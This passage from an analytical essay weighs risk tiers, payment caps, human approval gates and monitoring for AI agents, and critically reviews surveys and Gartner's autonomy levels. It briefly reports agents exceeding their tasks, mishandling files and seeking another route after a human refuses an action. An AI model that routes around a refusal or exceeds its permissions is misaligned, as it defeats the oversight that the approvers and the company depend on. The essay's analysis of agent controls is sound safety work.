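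For version 3, the paper gives good reason to apply the payment cap and the rule on changed bank accounts before the payment is made. It does not show that monitoring is useless, and Nagaraj and Lee consider monitoring decisive for reversible harm.

### Rare, severe losses

One objection to tiers is that they can hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an unrecoverable $30 million loss. Its average loss is $30,000 a year, the same as version 2's, so a company that tiers by average loss would give both agents the same controls.

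Expected shortfall distinguishes the two versions. The $30 million loss occurs in one in ten of the worst 1% of years, so the average loss across those years is $3 million, compared with $30,000 for version 2. A hard gate on the largest possible loss also distinguishes them, and it doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability. That is useful because nobody can detect a 1 in 1,000 chance from a few years of records.

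Neither remedy covers the risk that agents on one model fail together. If a faulty model update affects 100 copies of version 2 on the same day, the company loses $3 million, the same as from version 3, even though none of the copies is in the highest tier. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, 256 agents on one model needed about five times as much protection per agent against a bad outcome as 256 independent agents. An organisation should therefore also add up the possible loss for each model and credential that its agents share.

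### Approval fatigue

The highest tier depends on people to approve risky actions, and people approve many actions they should refuse. In a randomised experiment described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who decided case by case approved 96 of 238 actions that went beyond the agent's task (40.3%). They therefore blocked about 60%, while Nagaraj and Lee's example would require 98.3%. The participants do not appear to have been trained finance staff, and a good payment screen could help a clerk do better, but the gap is large.

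In an early sample of 94 participants, those who wrote rules for an agent in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who decided case by case. Only 16 people wrote rules, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 40 points. The direction of the difference still matters for tiering because it suggests that the rules users write can be weaker than their judgement in the moment.

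Those approval rates do not measure fatigue itself. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, gives more direct evidence. Participants described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit or a deadline rather than growing trust, which makes it poor evidence for a promotion. The study also points out that agents look for another route after a refusal. An approver may have to refuse the same outcome several times, and one mistaken approval is enough to allow it.

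*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of requests in one session. In 31, the request did not explain the effect of the action, so even an attentive user could have approved it without understanding the risk. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot be used to estimate how often approval prevents harm.

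Even a well-rested approver may lack the information needed to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may be elsewhere in the workflow, as when version 3 pays a supplier whose bank account it has just changed.

Approval fatigue is a stronger argument against asking people to approve everything than against tiers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate with three stages. Rules first block dangerous actions, then other rules allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The rules sort actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they could do.

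Suppose version 3 makes 200 payments a day and the approver has 100 minutes to review them. Reviewing every payment leaves 30 seconds for each. If rules handle all but ten, the approver has ten minutes for each of those, enough to phone a supplier. But rules that are too coarse block safe payments, and rules that are too detailed become a burden to maintain. If a rule wrongly allows a payment, nobody reviews it.

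Approving only the agent's plan would also save time, but Microsoft points out that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one incident and change its plan between any two calls. Version 3 should keep the cap even when an approver is present, because a cap is as effective on the last payment of the day as on the first.

### Gartner's case against uniform controls

Strict rules can also push staff towards tools that the company does not control. Gartner (2026), a business and technology research firm, argues that uniform controls cause two kinds of failure. Too much restriction on simple agents slows work and encourages "shadow development", in which staff build tools outside the official process. Too little restriction on autonomous agents increases security and compliance risks. Gartner recommends four levels:

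| Level | What the agent may do | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Observe | Read defined data and show results only to the user who asked | Limited data access, user login, usage logs, basic tests |
| 2: Advise | Draft or recommend, while people carry out every action | Level 1 controls, accuracy tests, training on when to rely on the agent |
| 3: Act with approval | Change data or send messages after a person approves each action | Security tests, approval records, plans for incidents |
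| 4: Act autonomously | Act within set limits, while people review exceptions and logs | Continuous monitoring, enforced limits, fast rollback, automatic shutdown |

This is analyst opinion, and the announcement gives no data or method. Gartner also forecasts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discover only after production incidents. CIO Dive reports the stronger claim that 40% of companies will decommission agents. Under Gartner's wording, a company that took one permission away from an agent would count, and a demotion can be a sign that governance is working.

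Gartner says failures are most likely when organisations confuse an agent's ability to act with the scope of its access, but its four levels mainly describe how independently the agent acts. Version 2 would probably be at Level 1, with light controls, whether it could read ten invoices or every contract in the company. Version 1 could be at Level 4 if it made dummy payments unsupervised on its sealed network. An organisation that uses these levels needs a separate label for access and environment.

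The warning about shadow tools is plausible, and losses from those tools could outweigh the benefit of stricter rules. Suppose ten teams use agents like version 2, and ordinary middle-tier controls leave each with an expected loss of $3,000 a year, or $30,000 in total. Stricter rules cut the expected loss to $1,000 for nine of the teams, but the tenth gives up and uses an unapproved agent with an expected loss of $30,000. The company's total expected loss rises to $39,000.

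The objection that strict rules push staff toward unapproved tools has less force in the highest tier. An employee can paste an invoice into a personal chatbot account, but cannot build an unofficial payment agent without a payment credential. A company that guards those credentials well can therefore be strict about payments without causing many such agents to appear. For reading and drafting, it is better to offer an approved tool that staff can start using quickly.

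Assigning agents to tiers takes work, and the number of agents may grow quickly. Gartner (2026) predicted in April that an average Fortune Global 500 company would have more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. Classifying that many at 15 minutes each would take one person 37,500 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work. Gartner's figure is only a forecast, but a company with even a tenth as many agents would need software to sort the simple cases. Gartner also reports that only 13% of organisations think they have the right governance for agents.

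### Surveys on privilege and incidents

If the argument for containment is right, organisations that give AI too much access should have more incidents. The most direct figures come from Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026). Teleport, which sells software for controlling access to infrastructure, commissioned the survey from Eleven Market Research, which interviewed 205 security leaders by telephone in December 2025. Their organisations spanned seven industries and ranged from 500 to more than 10,000 employees. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* describes them as US leaders.

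In Teleport's survey, 76% of organisations whose AI systems had more access than they needed reported an incident, compared with 17% of those that limited access to what the task required. These figures include suspected as well as confirmed incidents. Overall, 35% of organisations had confirmed an incident and another 24% suspected one, but Teleport does not give this breakdown for the two access groups.

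Teleport does not give the size of the groups either. An overall rate of 59% implies that roughly 145 organisations, about 70% of the total, were in the high-access group and about 60 were in the other. The 17% would then be about ten organisations, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 28%. Even so, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The same 70% of respondents said their AI had more access than a person in the same role would get. If Teleport used that question to divide the groups, the "over-privileged" group may include systems that had only the access they needed. For example, an agent that checks logs on 1,000 servers may need more access than an employee who checks five.

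There are several ways to explain the gap without excess access causing incidents:

- Companies that use AI heavily may grant it more access and also have more chances for something to go wrong.
- A security leader who has just dealt with an incident may be more likely to describe the AI's access as excessive. The same person answered both questions.
- Companies with better monitoring may find more incidents. This could also hide a real difference, if companies with loose access tend to miss theirs.

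Teleport calls access the most predictive factor it found, ahead of industry, maturity and confidence, but reports no analysis that adjusts for the others. Organisations that were confident in their AI had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest, yet making a company less confident would probably not in itself prevent incidents. Access is a much more plausible cause, but the survey's evidence for it is the same kind of correlation.

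Headlines have also overstated the survey's findings. The press release from Teleport (2026) makes a causal claim, that over-privileged systems "drive" a higher incident rate. It also says that companies with excessive permissions have 4.5 times more incidents, and InfoQ's *Teleport Report Finds Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise in Security* (2026) repeats the comparison. The survey counted organisations that had at least one incident, whether they had one or fifty, so the result doesn't measure the number of incidents or their cost.

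InfoQ also reports a Lumos Identity survey in which 96% of organisations had an identity-related incident in the past year, and 55% named excessive privilege as a contributing factor. These incidents are not specific to AI, and the 55% figure reflects what respondents believed contributed. Because nearly every organisation was affected, there is also almost no incident-free group for comparison.

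### Testing whether tiering reduces harm

Even if excess access causes incidents, these surveys would support least privilege, not tiering in particular. A company could give every agent the narrowest access it needs without assigning any tiers, and Teleport would count it in the 17% group. A company with a detailed tier scheme could still leave a powerful token on a developer's laptop.

A fair test would compare similar teams with and without tiers. A large company could randomly choose 20 of its 40 business units to adopt tiers in January and let the others follow in July. It would record confirmed incidents, unrecoverable losses, the time spent on approvals, the work the agents completed and the use of unapproved tools. Both groups should have the same security budget, or the test would measure the effect of extra spending as well as tiering.

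Serious incidents would probably be too rare to show whether the tiers work. If one unit in twenty has a serious incident in six months, we would expect only one in each group. The company could also plant decoy payment tokens and false invoices in every unit, then measure how many led to a harmful action and how much the agent could have lost. This would test whether tiers improve containment, but only against the attacks the company thought to plant. Testing whether they reduce real losses would take many more companies or many more years.
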